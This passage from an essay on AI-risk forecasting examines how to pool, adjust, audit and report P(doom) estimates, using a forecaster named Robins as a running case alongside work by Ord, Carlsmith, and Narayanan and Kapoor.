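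The same method would keep Robins from pushing his estimate towards zero by multiplying. Suppose the public evidence supports either a 60% chance of doom (the alarming reading) or a 0.5% chance (the reassuring reading). His 42.22% then means he is about 70% sure of the alarming reading, and the superforecasters' 0.88% means they are about 0.6% sure of it. Multiplying the corresponding odds gives a 1.5% chance that the alarming reading is right, and so a 1.4% chance of doom. This is still very low, because the superforecasters' figure implies near-certainty about the reassuring reading. That certainty is doubtful, since a median of 0.88% could also come from people who haven't thought in terms of two readings.

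### Whether a very low forecast should dominate

Suppose two engineers inspect a bridge. One says it has a 50% chance of collapsing today and the other says one in a trillion. With equal weights, the logarithmic average is about one in a million, which would mean the bridge is safe to cross. The linear average is 25%. Nearly everyone would stay off the bridge, because the second engineer may have missed something.

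Now suppose someone who has only seen the bridge from a distance gives it a 10% chance of collapsing, while the engineer who maintains it says either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The linear average is about 5% in both cases, so the engineer's estimate barely affects it. The logarithmic average is 1.0% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. The low estimate should dominate here because it is based on knowledge that the other person lacks.

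For AI risk, the issue is whether the superforecasters' 0.88% is more like the maintenance engineer's figure or the trillion-to-one figure. If they had said 0.01% instead, Robins's linear average would have fallen only from 17.4% to 16.9%, but the logarithmic average would have fallen from 4.9% to 0.35%. The logarithmic average depends heavily on a distinction between small probabilities that nobody can check, so Robins had a good reason not to let the low number dominate.

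His formula has the opposite weakness. Of the 17.42%, 16.9 percentage points come from his own inside view and only 0.5 from the superforecasters, so he could not have gone below 16.9% even if they had put the risk at zero. His 2025 arithmetic had set a ceiling on the answer, whereas the 2026 formula sets a floor at 40% of whatever his chain of claims produces. A linear average is therefore poor protection against an inside view that is far too high.

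### What tests of pooling have found

Researchers can compare pooling rules on questions that have resolved. They often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues tested pooling rules on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the logarithmic average beat both the linear average and the median. In a 1978 study, 11 groups of four people answered general knowledge questions, and there was little difference between the pooling rules. The individual probabilities in that study all lay between 5% and 95%, a range in which the linear and logarithmic averages are usually close.

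A comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus also favoured the logarithmic average, but the choice of weights mattered more:

| Brier score | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Logarithmic average | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Recent tests on AI forecasters are consistent with this. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from pairs of language models, using weights learned from separate questions. In 11 of 16 groups, a linear combination of two weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. Adding more models did not reliably help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages several runs of one AI forecasting system and proves that the linear average has a better Brier score than the typical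 run. The paper still favors the logarithmic average on one set of questions, and describes that preference as "empirical, not formal".

Some forecasters also extremize the pooled forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. One reason is that each person in a crowd may have only part of the evidence, and so be less confident than someone who had all of it. For two people with equal weights, a power of 1 gives the logarithmic average and a power of 2 gives the multiplicative rule, so choosing a power means guessing how separate their evidence is.

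Extremizing did best in the 2014 geopolitical study, but the researchers had picked the power that best fitted those same questions. On Metaculus, a power of 2.5 slightly improved the Brier score of the recency-weighted forecasts but worsened their logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A power of 1.5 did better on recent questions. The Metaculus crowd was clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power that suited the older questions could make newer forecasts worse.

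These results offer little guidance on the probability of AI doom. Most come from pooling many forecasts of ordinary events, whereas Robins had two numbers that differed 48-fold. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors near zero. If an event has a true probability of 1%, someone who says 0.01% can expect a score only 0.0001 worse than someone who says 1%. A rule could therefore win these comparisons while handling tiny probabilities badly, and the linear and logarithmic averages differ most when probabilities are tiny. There are also no past existential catastrophes from which to learn the right weights.

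Extremizing is especially risky here because the direction of the adjustment depends on the neutral point chosen. Raising the odds of Robins's logarithmic average to the power 1.5, which treats 50% as neutral, would lower it from 4.9% to 1.2%. But one version of the method pushes forecasts away from a historical base rate instead. If that base rate were 1%, the same power would raise the 4.9% to 10.5%. A forecaster who can't say which direction is right shouldn't extremize.

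### Averaging two different events

All these calculations use Robins's two inputs as he gave them, but the inputs have different deadlines, and only his own probability includes permanent dictatorships that kill few people. So 17.42% is not the average of his probability and the superforecasters' for any single event.

Using their 2.4% figure for 2100 reduces the mismatch in deadlines. The linear average rises only to 18.3%, but the logarithmic average rises from 4.9% to 8.7%.

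The mismatch in events can matter more. If the earlier reconstruction of Robins's flowchart is right, about 32.9 points of his inside view come from a hostile superintelligence and 9.3 points from futures in which no AI seizes control. Suppose the first kind of future would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the second kind would not. Then only the 32.9% has a counterpart in the superforecasters' answers. The linear average of 32.9% and 2.4% is 14.6%, and adding back the other 9.3 points gives 23.9%. The logarithmic average gives a total of 16.8%.

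Leaving the 9.3 points unchanged probably gives Robins's view too much weight, since the superforecasters might also have thought a permanent dictatorship less likely than he does. But they weren't asked about that, and averaging that part of his estimate with their answer to another question doesn't show what they would have said.

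## Allowing for flawed arguments, biases and double counting

Robins gave superforecasters 60% of the weight because their low median suggested to him that something was wrong with his own model. A forecaster can also allow for that possibility without asking what anyone else thinks. Doubt about an argument can raise an estimate as well as lower it, though many people respond by lowering theirs a little "to be safe".

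### The chance that the argument is unsound

Suppose a scientific report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not simply adopt this figure. It is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then:

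P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

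Flaws are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Since many errors never lead to a retraction, the true rate of flaws must be higher. To estimate P(A), they ask whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculation is correct:

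P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

Robins made a mistake in his calculation in 2025, when he multiplied a probability instead of the odds. His model is also flawed if the earlier reconstruction of his flowchart is right, because it counts merely mediocre futures as doom. The theory behind the model includes general assumptions, such as that a much more intelligent agent can usually overpower a less intelligent one. Someone who gave the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model 70% and the calculation 90% would give the whole argument about a 50% chance of being sound.

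With P(A) at 50% and a 2% chance of doom if the argument fails, Robins's estimate falls by roughly half, from 42% to 22%. But someone with the same doubts whose argument gives 0.1% should raise their estimate about tenfold, to about 1%.

Doubt moves an estimate towards P(X | not A), the fallback probability. The table keeps P(A) at 50% and changes only the fallback.

| Fallback probability | Result for someone at 42.22% | Result for someone at 0.1% |
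|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.1% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 22.1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 26.1% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 33.6% | 12.6% |
| 60% | 51.1% | 30.1% |

Ord and colleagues say the fallback is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. For AI, the fallback is the probability someone would assign after setting aside their best argument. Lohn's point that experts have little besides best guesses applies even more strongly to this probability.

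A flaw in the argument for doom can make the estimated risk too low as well as too high, though people often assume that humanity will be fine if the argument fails. Suppose half of the possible flaws in Robins's chain exaggerate the danger, and correcting them would give 5%, while the other half understate it, and correcting them would give 60%. The fallback is then the average, 32.5%, and his estimate falls only to 37.4%.

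The doubt should also cover only possibilities the chain leaves out. Robins's chain already includes a 15% chance that intelligence yields moral goodness, so lowering P(A) because AI might be moral counts that possibility twice.

The formula makes near-certainty especially hard to justify. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put his P(doom) at 99.99%. If humanity would have an even chance of survival were his argument flawed, 99.99% would require the chance of a flaw to be at most one in 5,000, even if a sound version of the argument made doom certain. At the other extreme, a 2023 essay by Carlsmith quotes the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. With a fallback probability of 2% if his argument is flawed, this estimate requires the chance of a flaw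 to be at most one in 100,000. Both limits are well below the 0.1% estimate for retractions.

A second argument reduces the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. Two independent arguments that each have a 50% chance of being unsound have only a 25% chance of both being unsound. If both put the chance of doom at 42.22%, and the fallback estimate when neither is sound is 2%, the overall estimate is 32%, compared with 22% for one argument alone. However, many arguments about AI risk rely on the same ideas about intelligence and goals, so a second one often adds much less than this.

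### Biases that push estimates up

The forecaster Nuño Sempere has given three reasons to distrust high estimates of AI risk. They concern which arguments people find and spread, social pressures in the community that worries about AI, and long chains of reasoning that rely on imprecise concepts.

The selection of arguments can mislead. Suppose there are 20 good reasons to expect doom and 20 equally good reasons to expect survival. People who are worried about AI spend years looking for reasons to worry and find 16 of them. Few people work on explaining why AI will be fine, so only four of the reassuring reasons are published. A reader who compares 16 with four will think the case for doom is overwhelming, although the two sides are equally strong. To correct for this, the reader has to estimate how many reassuring reasons would have been found if as many people had looked for them.

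Selection also affects who gives estimates. A participant in the forum discussion of Carlsmith's 2021 report pointed out that people who think an AI catastrophe is likely are more inclined to work on AI safety. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus a random error, the field will attract people who overestimate the risk, and its average will be too high. But some people may be better at noticing danger early, and if they join the field first, its average could be more accurate than everyone else's. The participant concluded that even the direction of the correction for selection wasn't clear.

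Social pressure can also bias estimates. Someone whose colleagues all put the risk at 30% may find it awkward to say 1%, especially if their job depends on the risk being serious. This pressure also makes agreement less informative, because ten colleagues who reached 30% by talking to one another provide much less evidence than ten people who reached it separately.

Robins's chain illustrates the problem of imprecise concepts. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, he called "AGI", "soon" and "safe" poorly defined and gave each a more exact meaning, but he used "aligned" in different senses. One claim is about whether AI will by default be aligned to human interests, and another is about whether people can align a superintelligence to its creators' wishes. An AI that serves the dictator who created it is aligned to its creator's wishes but perhaps not to human interests. Robins nevertheless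 gave an 80% chance that an aligned superintelligence would lead to utopia. In 2026 he conceded that the phrase "smuggles in a lot of assumptions", including whose values the AI would follow.

If a word might change its meaning at five places in a chain, and each place has a 10% chance of breaking the argument, the chance that none of them breaks it is 59%. This is a reason to lower P(A), but lowering P(A) doesn't always lower the estimate. For example, assuming that every obedient AI is safe understates the risk from dictators.

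### Biases that push estimates down

Other biases make published estimates too low. Rob Bensinger, who disputed Carlsmith's original 5%, gave several examples of effective altruist organisations and writers that he thought had understated the risk or how soon it might arrive. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that there was "at least" a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He gave no upper figure, so readers were likely to remember 10% as his estimate. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the chance of machine intelligence causing a severe or even existential catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have seen a more than 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the future's value.

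Bensinger's evidence for the 80% figure was weak, since it came from private correspondence. Another participant offered to bet against the figure, and Carlsmith said it conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside Bensinger's institute. Carlsmith also warned that people can overstate a risk out of caution. But Bensinger was right that uncertainty about AI is a reason to publish a wider range, and a range of 1% to 10% covers only low probabilities.

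One participant summarized the dispute as several published estimates of around 3% against safety researchers' estimates of around 30%. Each group was biased towards its own number. People who published low estimates protected their credibility, and the safety researchers had joined the field because they were worried. A forecaster can know that both biases exist without knowing which is larger.

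Carlsmith later described another downward bias he had found in himself. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would develop sufficiently advanced and agentic AI by then at 65%. These imply that, once such AI existed, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. If he could predict that fear and thought it would be justified, his estimate should already have been higher.

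He blames the gap on gut feelings, which respond poorly to things that still seem abstract. People know that they will die, but a doctor's estimate in months still comes as a shock. To show the effect on an estimate, he imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be "scary smart". This person guesses that doom is 20% likely if it is and 10% likely if it isn't, which averages 18%. But if seeing such a model would take them to 50%, the correct average today is:

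0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

(The match with Robins's inside view is a coincidence.)

Because today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, there is also a limit on how likely a large increase can be. If an estimate p has a chance q of rising to x times its present size, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the expected value. This contribution can't exceed p, so q can be at most 1/x. Someone whose estimate is 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%.

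Carlsmith uses this rule to challenge people who say they will take AI risk seriously only once a leading journal publishes the case for it. If they think there is a 10% chance of publication, and that publication would raise their estimate of the risk to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.1%. The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone whose estimate is 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance that it will ever fall to 99%.

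Robins could have run this test in June 2025. Suppose he had thought there was a 25% chance that insiders would speak out within a year, and that their warnings would raise his estimate to 17%. That possibility alone would have contributed 4.25 percentage points to his June estimate, more than the 3.38% he published.

A person can still expect to become somewhat more worried over time. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They are 80% sure that they will see no sign and that their estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe is in the same position. But a missing sign can't justify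 the person in the boat raising their estimate from 8% to 50%, because they already expected it to be missing.

People shouldn't always trust their future fear. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that once on the plane they will think a crash is much more likely, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more because that self will have more information, and he says he would defer to a calmer future self too. He also warns against staying close to an old estimate just to look consistent. If the old number was badly wrong, it is better to say "oops" and change it.

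### Counting the same evidence twice

Adjustments that are reasonable individually can be too strong together because they overlap. In June 2025 Robins applied separate factors for superforecasters' low estimates (0.2), failed predictions of doom (0.75) and insiders' apparent calm (0.6). But superforecasters often start from how rarely similar things have happened, and they can also see that insiders seem calm, so their low estimates may already include both of the other considerations.

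The table starts from Robins's original inside view of 30.63% and multiplies the odds.

| How much of the other two factors is new | Combined factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, because superforecasters already counted them | 0.2 | 8.1% |
| Half, taking the square root of the other two combined | 0.134 | 5.6% |
| All | 0.09 | 3.8% |

If the failed predictions and the calm of insiders add no evidence beyond the superforecasters' opinion, their two factors should be dropped and the estimate should stay at 8.1%. Counting them separately would cut it by more than half.

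To find out how much is new, the forecaster has to estimate each factor given the earlier evidence. Suppose that, among worlds where superforecasters give low estimates, insiders seem calm in 85% of the doomed ones and 90% of the safe ones. The factor for calm insiders is then 0.94 instead of 0.6. One of Robins's readers similarly said that the opinions of people at AI companies were probably not independent of the superforecasters' opinions. He added that concern at AI companies could even be evidence for doom, since people there have an interest in believing that their work is safe.

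The same evidence can also be counted twice, once in the chain of claims and again in the later adjustments. In his 2025 post, Robins gave a 20% chance that humans would stop a misaligned AI, partly because AI companies were not stupid and did not "have a death wish". He then gave nearly the same reason for the 0.6 for calm insiders. He also deferred to experts inside the chain. He was sceptical that people could align a superintelligence, but still gave the work a reasonable chance of success and asked who he was to contradict Ilya Sutskever, one of the field's best-known researchers.

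To see how much the double counting matters, suppose that Robins would have given humans only a 10% chance of stopping a misaligned AI without the remark about a death wish. The reconstructed flowchart would then have given an inside view of 32.9% instead of 30.63%. Applying the 0.6 for calm insiders gives 22.8%, compared with 20.9% when the remark is counted twice. The double counting therefore lowers the estimate by about two percentage points here, much less than the overlap between the three factors could.

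Robins's 2026 method makes a larger mistake possible. His 60% weight on superforecasters already allows for the chance that his own model is wrong. Suppose he first applied the formula for unsound arguments, with P(A) at 50% and a fallback of 2%, and then gave superforecasters their 60%. His estimate would fall from 42.2% to 22.1% and then to 9.4%, whereas the superforecaster weighting alone would bring it to 17.4%. If both steps express the same doubt about his model, he should use only one.

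### Lists that lean one way and land on a gut feeling

Corrections for bias can be as one-sided as Robins's three factors were. If Robins decided that the selection of arguments had made doom look too likely and halved his odds, his 42.22% would become 26.8%. If he also decided that the published estimates he had read were too low and doubled his odds to correct for this, he would be back at 42.22%. The sizes of these corrections are invented, but he has no measurements favouring one correction over the other.

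The choice of when to look for biases can be biased too. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins recalls lowering his 37.5% because it "seemed far too high for me". If the chain had given 3%, he might have published that number without adjusting it. People who check only surprising results for errors will tend to end up near their original opinion, whether the result was surprisingly high or surprisingly low.

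His gut feeling of 3% during the debate with Shapira was close to his calculated result. He thought this was because the same three considerations had shaped both. If so, their agreement adds no evidence that either is right. Nor would it if he had chosen the factors to fit his intuition.

The discomfort that prompted the adjustment was also weak evidence. Carlsmith used to think that if his gut wasn't convinced by the case for AI risk, perhaps he should be more sceptical of it. He now gives that gut feeling less weight, which fits the two-worlds test. A university student with an ordinary life in 2025 would probably have felt that 37.5% was far too high whether or not it was accurate, so the feeling has a Bayes factor close to 1.

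Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at between 10% and 20%. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". That may be true of many headline numbers. It is also a reason not to adjust a calculation until it matches one's gut feeling, since the calculation was supposed to be a check on that feeling.

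The forecaster can measure how much a gut feeling changes the estimate by calculating the Bayes factor needed to reach the probability it suggests. Moving from 37.5% to 3% takes a Bayes factor of about 0.05, which means evidence 19 times as likely if humanity is safe as if it is doomed. Robins's three factors, applied correctly, together amounted to only 11-to-1 evidence. Someone who wouldn't have claimed 19-to-1 evidence before knowing that 3% required it shouldn't claim it afterwards.

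### Whether adjustments should be a separate step

Shapira wanted to make every consideration a stop on the Doom Train, with the stops as close to independent as possible, rather than have a separate category of adjustments. He thought that multiplying by extra factors meant assuming, without saying so, that the factors were independent of each other and that no others mattered. He admitted that his own train was also somewhat ad hoc, but putting everything in one list would at least make it easier to notice when two items overlapped.

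He also doubted that there was a single expert opinion to adjust towards, because guests on his show who rejected doom disagreed with many different steps of the argument. Robins said he would probably trust superforecasters less if their reasons turned out to vary as much.

Robins still wanted a separate step for lowering his inside-view number on learning that experts disagreed, however strongly he believed in it, as in his example of the vaccine sceptic. He described his inside view as the number he would reach alone in a room, with no other people and no historical record to consult. His chain did not match this description, since it already included other people's opinions and companies' likely behaviour. But he was right to want a separate step, because no claim about AI in the chain can represent the chance that he has misunderstood the whole subject.

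As a compromise, one of his readers suggested adding a factor for some other flaw in the reasoning for doom. In Shapira's scheme this would be another stop on the train, and a 50% chance of its being true would reduce Robins's 42.22% to 21.1%. But getting off at a stop means avoiding doom, so this version assumes that humanity is safe whenever the argument is flawed. It is the formula for unsound arguments with a fallback of zero. Treating the flaw as a separate branch with its own probability of doom avoids that assumption, and with a fallback of 10% the result is 26.1%.

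Shapira is therefore right about most considerations, which belong with the claims they concern. If insiders' calm is evidence that companies can control their systems, it should raise the probability that humans stop a misaligned AI. If a superforecaster explains why governments would respond to early disasters, that reason belongs with the same claim. But failed predictions of doom suggest that persuasive arguments for doom are often wrong, so they should lower P(A). A superforecaster's unexplained number doesn't belong to any one claim either, so it needs its own weight. Robins is right to keep both outside the chain, where a reader who disagrees with them can remove them without rebuilding the rest.

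### Auditing the adjustments

A forecaster can check a list of adjustments in eight steps:

1. Write down the observation behind each adjustment. "I may be biased" is too vague to check, but "nearly everyone I have read on this subject works in AI safety" is specific enough.
2. Search the chain of claims for the same observation. If it is already there, remove it from one place and recalculate.
3. Move any consideration about a particular claim into that claim's probability. Leave outside the chain only doubts about the argument as a whole and estimates from other people.
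4. Put the remaining adjustments in order and estimate each one as if the earlier ones were already known. If two have the same source, the later one should have a factor close to 1.
5. For every bias that might have raised the estimate, look for one that might have lowered it. If there is no evidence about which is larger, leave the estimate alone and widen the range around it.
6. Choose the fallback probability by asking what you would believe if you had never heard the argument, and include the ways in which it might understate the risk. If a weight on other forecasters already covers the chance that your model is wrong, don't apply the formula for unsound arguments as well.
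7. Name two or three developments that you think are fairly likely in the next few years and write down what your estimate would be after each. If their average, weighted by how likely they are and including the case where none of them happens, differs from today's estimate, at least one of the numbers needs to change.
8. Apply the same adjustments to an inside view of 5% and one of 80%. If you would refuse to use them at either starting point, find out which adjustment you object to before using it on your own number.

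## Reporting the number and deciding what it can be used for

People repeat a P(doom) without the reasoning behind it, so anyone who publishes one has to choose a few facts to attach to it. Jason, the forum user who noticed the 9% ceiling in Robins's first estimate, suggested that *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* should open with both the 31% from the Doom Train and the 2.76% after the adjustments. Robins put both of his new figures at the top of his August 2026 post.

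### What a usable report contains

Two figures are still not enough for a reader who wants to compare the estimate with someone else's. This is how a fuller summary of the 2026 estimate might look:

| Item | Robins's estimate, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | "Doom", meaning either extinction or any outcome that makes human life significantly and irreversibly worse (he doesn't choose between them) |
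| Deadline | Doom by 2050, the date he uses when comparing his inside view with the superforecasters' median (the only date in his list of claims is 2040, for AGI) |
| Inside view | 42% |
| Adjustment | 60% linear weight on superforecasters' median of 0.88%, which lowers the estimate by 25 points |
| Considered and left out | Failed predictions of doom, and the behaviour of insiders |
| Final number | About 17% |
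| Range | 9% to 26%, if the weight on superforecasters is anywhere from 80% down to 40% |

Robins didn't give the range in the last row. He wrote only that he had wide error bars in both directions. People most often leave out the first two rows, which here show that he never settled which event he was estimating.

After someone misinterpreted his views, Scott Alexander set out his AGI forecast more clearly in *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, then gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That leaves a 25% chance of no AGI by 2045. A forecaster could likewise report P(doom) using one definition and several deadlines.

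In the working, the decimals in 17.42% help readers reproduce the calculation and find mistakes, but they are misleading in a headline. Robins called his 60% weight largely arbitrary, and a weight of 59% would have given 17.83%. "About 17%" is as precise as he could justify, and even that depends on his choice of a linear average.

Round numbers can mislead too. In a forum discussion about AI risk, one participant noticed that many people settle on about 5% and hardly anyone on 0.1%, although the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The participant suspected that 5% had come to mean "can't rule it out". Anyone who means that should say it in words, because a listener will reasonably take 5% to mean 50 times the risk of 0.1%.

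### What a range around a probability can mean

Sentinel, a forecasting team that publishes briefings on global risks, gave a 9% chance, with a range of 5% to 15%, that Iran or its proxies would strike Bulgaria or Romania before October 2026. In another briefing, it gave a 90% confidence interval of 0 to 20 for the most deaths Russia would inflict in a NATO country in a single incident before mid-August 2027. The range for deaths would turn out to be wrong if one attack killed 21 people, but the range for the chance of a strike can't be checked this way, because a strike either happens or it doesn't.

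A range around a probability needs an explanation because it can mean different things. It might be the spread of several people's answers, the results one person gets by trying different inputs, or how far a forecaster expects their estimate to move after learning more. As an example of the last kind, suppose someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and considers every bias equally likely. After seeing three heads in a row, they should give an 80% chance of heads on the next toss. If that toss is tails, their estimate falls to 67%. Someone who already knew that the coin lands heads 80% of the time would stay at 80%. Both would have accepted the same bet before the toss, but only the first had a reason to report a range, since their estimate would change with the result.

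In the debate with Shapira, Robins gave an estimate of 3%, with a 95% range of about 0.1% to 80% or 90%. If this range described what he might believe after learning much more, his 3% should equal the average of his possible future estimates. A 95% range leaves a 2.5% chance of ending up above its top. If the top is 80%, those cases alone contribute two of his three percentage points, so his estimates in all the other cases would have to average about 1%. He would then have been expecting further study to lower his estimate most of the time, with a small chance that it would convince him that doom was likely.

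That is a coherent view, but probably not what he meant. He had just said that he was "very not confident" in his predictions, and he may have given the range to repeat this. A forecaster who wants to give a range for future beliefs can avoid the problem by first listing a few possible discoveries and the estimate that would follow each one.

### Which number to publish

In Lewis's example of Adam, Beatrice and Charlie, one person's opinion counts one and a half times. The distortion is larger when many people adjust towards the same source. Suppose ten people have each reached 40% on their own, and all have read a survey that puts the risk at 1%. Each gives the survey 60% of the weight and publishes only the result, 16.6%. A second group trusts the first, so its members start from 16.6%, give the same survey 60% of the weight, and publish 7.2%. A third group starts from 7.2%, does the same,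 and publishes 3.5%.

By then the survey has 94% of the weight, although nobody meant to give it more than 60% and nobody has learned anything new since the first round. A newcomer would find many people with low estimates and could easily mistake those estimates for independent support for the survey.

Discounting people's estimates may also change what they report. In a discussion of biases that could inflate estimates of AI risk, one person said they listen to well-informed people with high estimates, find their arguments fairly persuasive, and then discount their numbers, ending near 5%. They realised that this gives the well-informed people a reason to state more extreme numbers. If readers halve every estimate, a writer who believes 30% has to say 60% to be understood. Once readers suspect this and start dividing by four, they will interpret an honest writer's 30% as 7.5%. Someone replied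 that such an incentive could exist but that they didn't see it having an effect. There seems to be no good evidence either way. Writers who publish the probability they assign to each claim let readers examine their reasoning as well as judge their honesty.

As Lewis argued, the adjusted number is the one to act on, but the inside view is more useful to share. A researcher who wants to combine the ten people's opinions needs their ten inside views, and should then adjust for the survey once. Writers rarely know how readers will use a number, so it is best to publish both and label them.

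### The case against using the numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all such estimates, however carefully people report them. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, but they think a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that forecasters can't supply one. They see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right.

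A probability can be based on past frequency. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. But nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

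A well-tested model can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has watched a huge asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, and we have no comparably well-tested models of either.

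The remaining way to judge a forecast is by the forecaster's own record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to distinguish from zero on the published chart. Narayanan and Kapoor say that past scores can't help us decide whom to believe, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks.

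They support this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always states the true probability. A second also knows it but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and the second forecaster loses very little on it. Luck affects their average scores much more than this difference does, so to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

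These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A long record on rare events is therefore possible, but it would cover events like coups and bridge collapses, and we still wouldn't know whether skill at forecasting those carries over to AI.

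Critics of P(doom) sometimes say that one-off events don't have probabilities. Scott Alexander has argued against that view, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They object to the quality of these particular estimates, which they accept could change in theory. Similarly, Shapira told Robins that people use prediction markets to estimate whether a war will break out, and that the difficulty of doing so doesn't make it bad reasoning. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks forecasting doom is illegitimate in principle, but it doesn't meet the demand for a justification that the public could accept.

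Narayanan and Kapoor say in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This principle is reasonable for a ban on open AI models, but it is a much weaker objection to a research grant. A government that accepts it still has to judge the risk, because turning down an effective and affordable precaution means acting as though the risk were small, even if no official has written down a probability.

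They are right that numbers can give officials a false sense of understanding. They mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They write that experts' vague fears become a precise-looking number, which then turns back into a vague feeling in a policymaker's mind. They would have forecasters predict milestones such as AI's effect on jobs, where they can build a track record. But superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks suggest that milestones are hard to predict too.

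### Estimates that depend on the framework

In 2026 a critic who accepts Bayesian reasoning argued that even a perfect reasoner couldn't settle on one figure for an unprecedented catastrophe. People with different priors usually converge as evidence accumulates, but only if their theories predict different things. The theory that AI will one day betray its makers and the theory that institutions will keep it in check may predict another year of impressive products and no catastrophe equally well. The Bayes factor between them is then 1, so seeing such a year doesn't bring their supporters any closer to agreement.

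Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 60% under one framework and 1% under another. Someone who finds the frameworks equally plausible arrives at 30.5%, and someone who gives the first a 10% chance of being right arrives at 6.9%. Ten quiet years would not change either estimate if both frameworks had predicted them equally well.

More evidence can even widen disagreement. If a new AI model finds thousands of security holes in widely used software, one person might raise their estimate of catastrophe because they see a step towards AI that can break out of any computer, while another might lower theirs because they see a tool for repairing software.

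If doom includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, no finite period of observation can confirm it, because people might recover later. Any practical test therefore has to specify how long the loss must last. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 definition of collapse used a million years. People who choose different durations are estimating the probability of different events.

As a remedy, the critic proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable warning sign and what it would mean. One suggested sign was an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing power illegally and without human help. In the example, suppose this has a 50% chance of happening within five years under the 60% framework and a 1% chance under the 1% framework. If it happens, the Bayes factor is 50, and one person moves from 30.5% to 59% while the other moves from 6.9% to 51%. If it doesn't,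 they fall to 21% and 4%.

One reader thought the argument would also rule out reasonable predictions. If aliens on a planet that had never suffered a meteor strike saw a moon-sized rock heading for them, they wouldn't call their chance of extinction unknowable. The critic agreed, but replied that the aliens would all accept the same physics, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. The reader also pointed out that each side's theory rests on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that people can investigate today.

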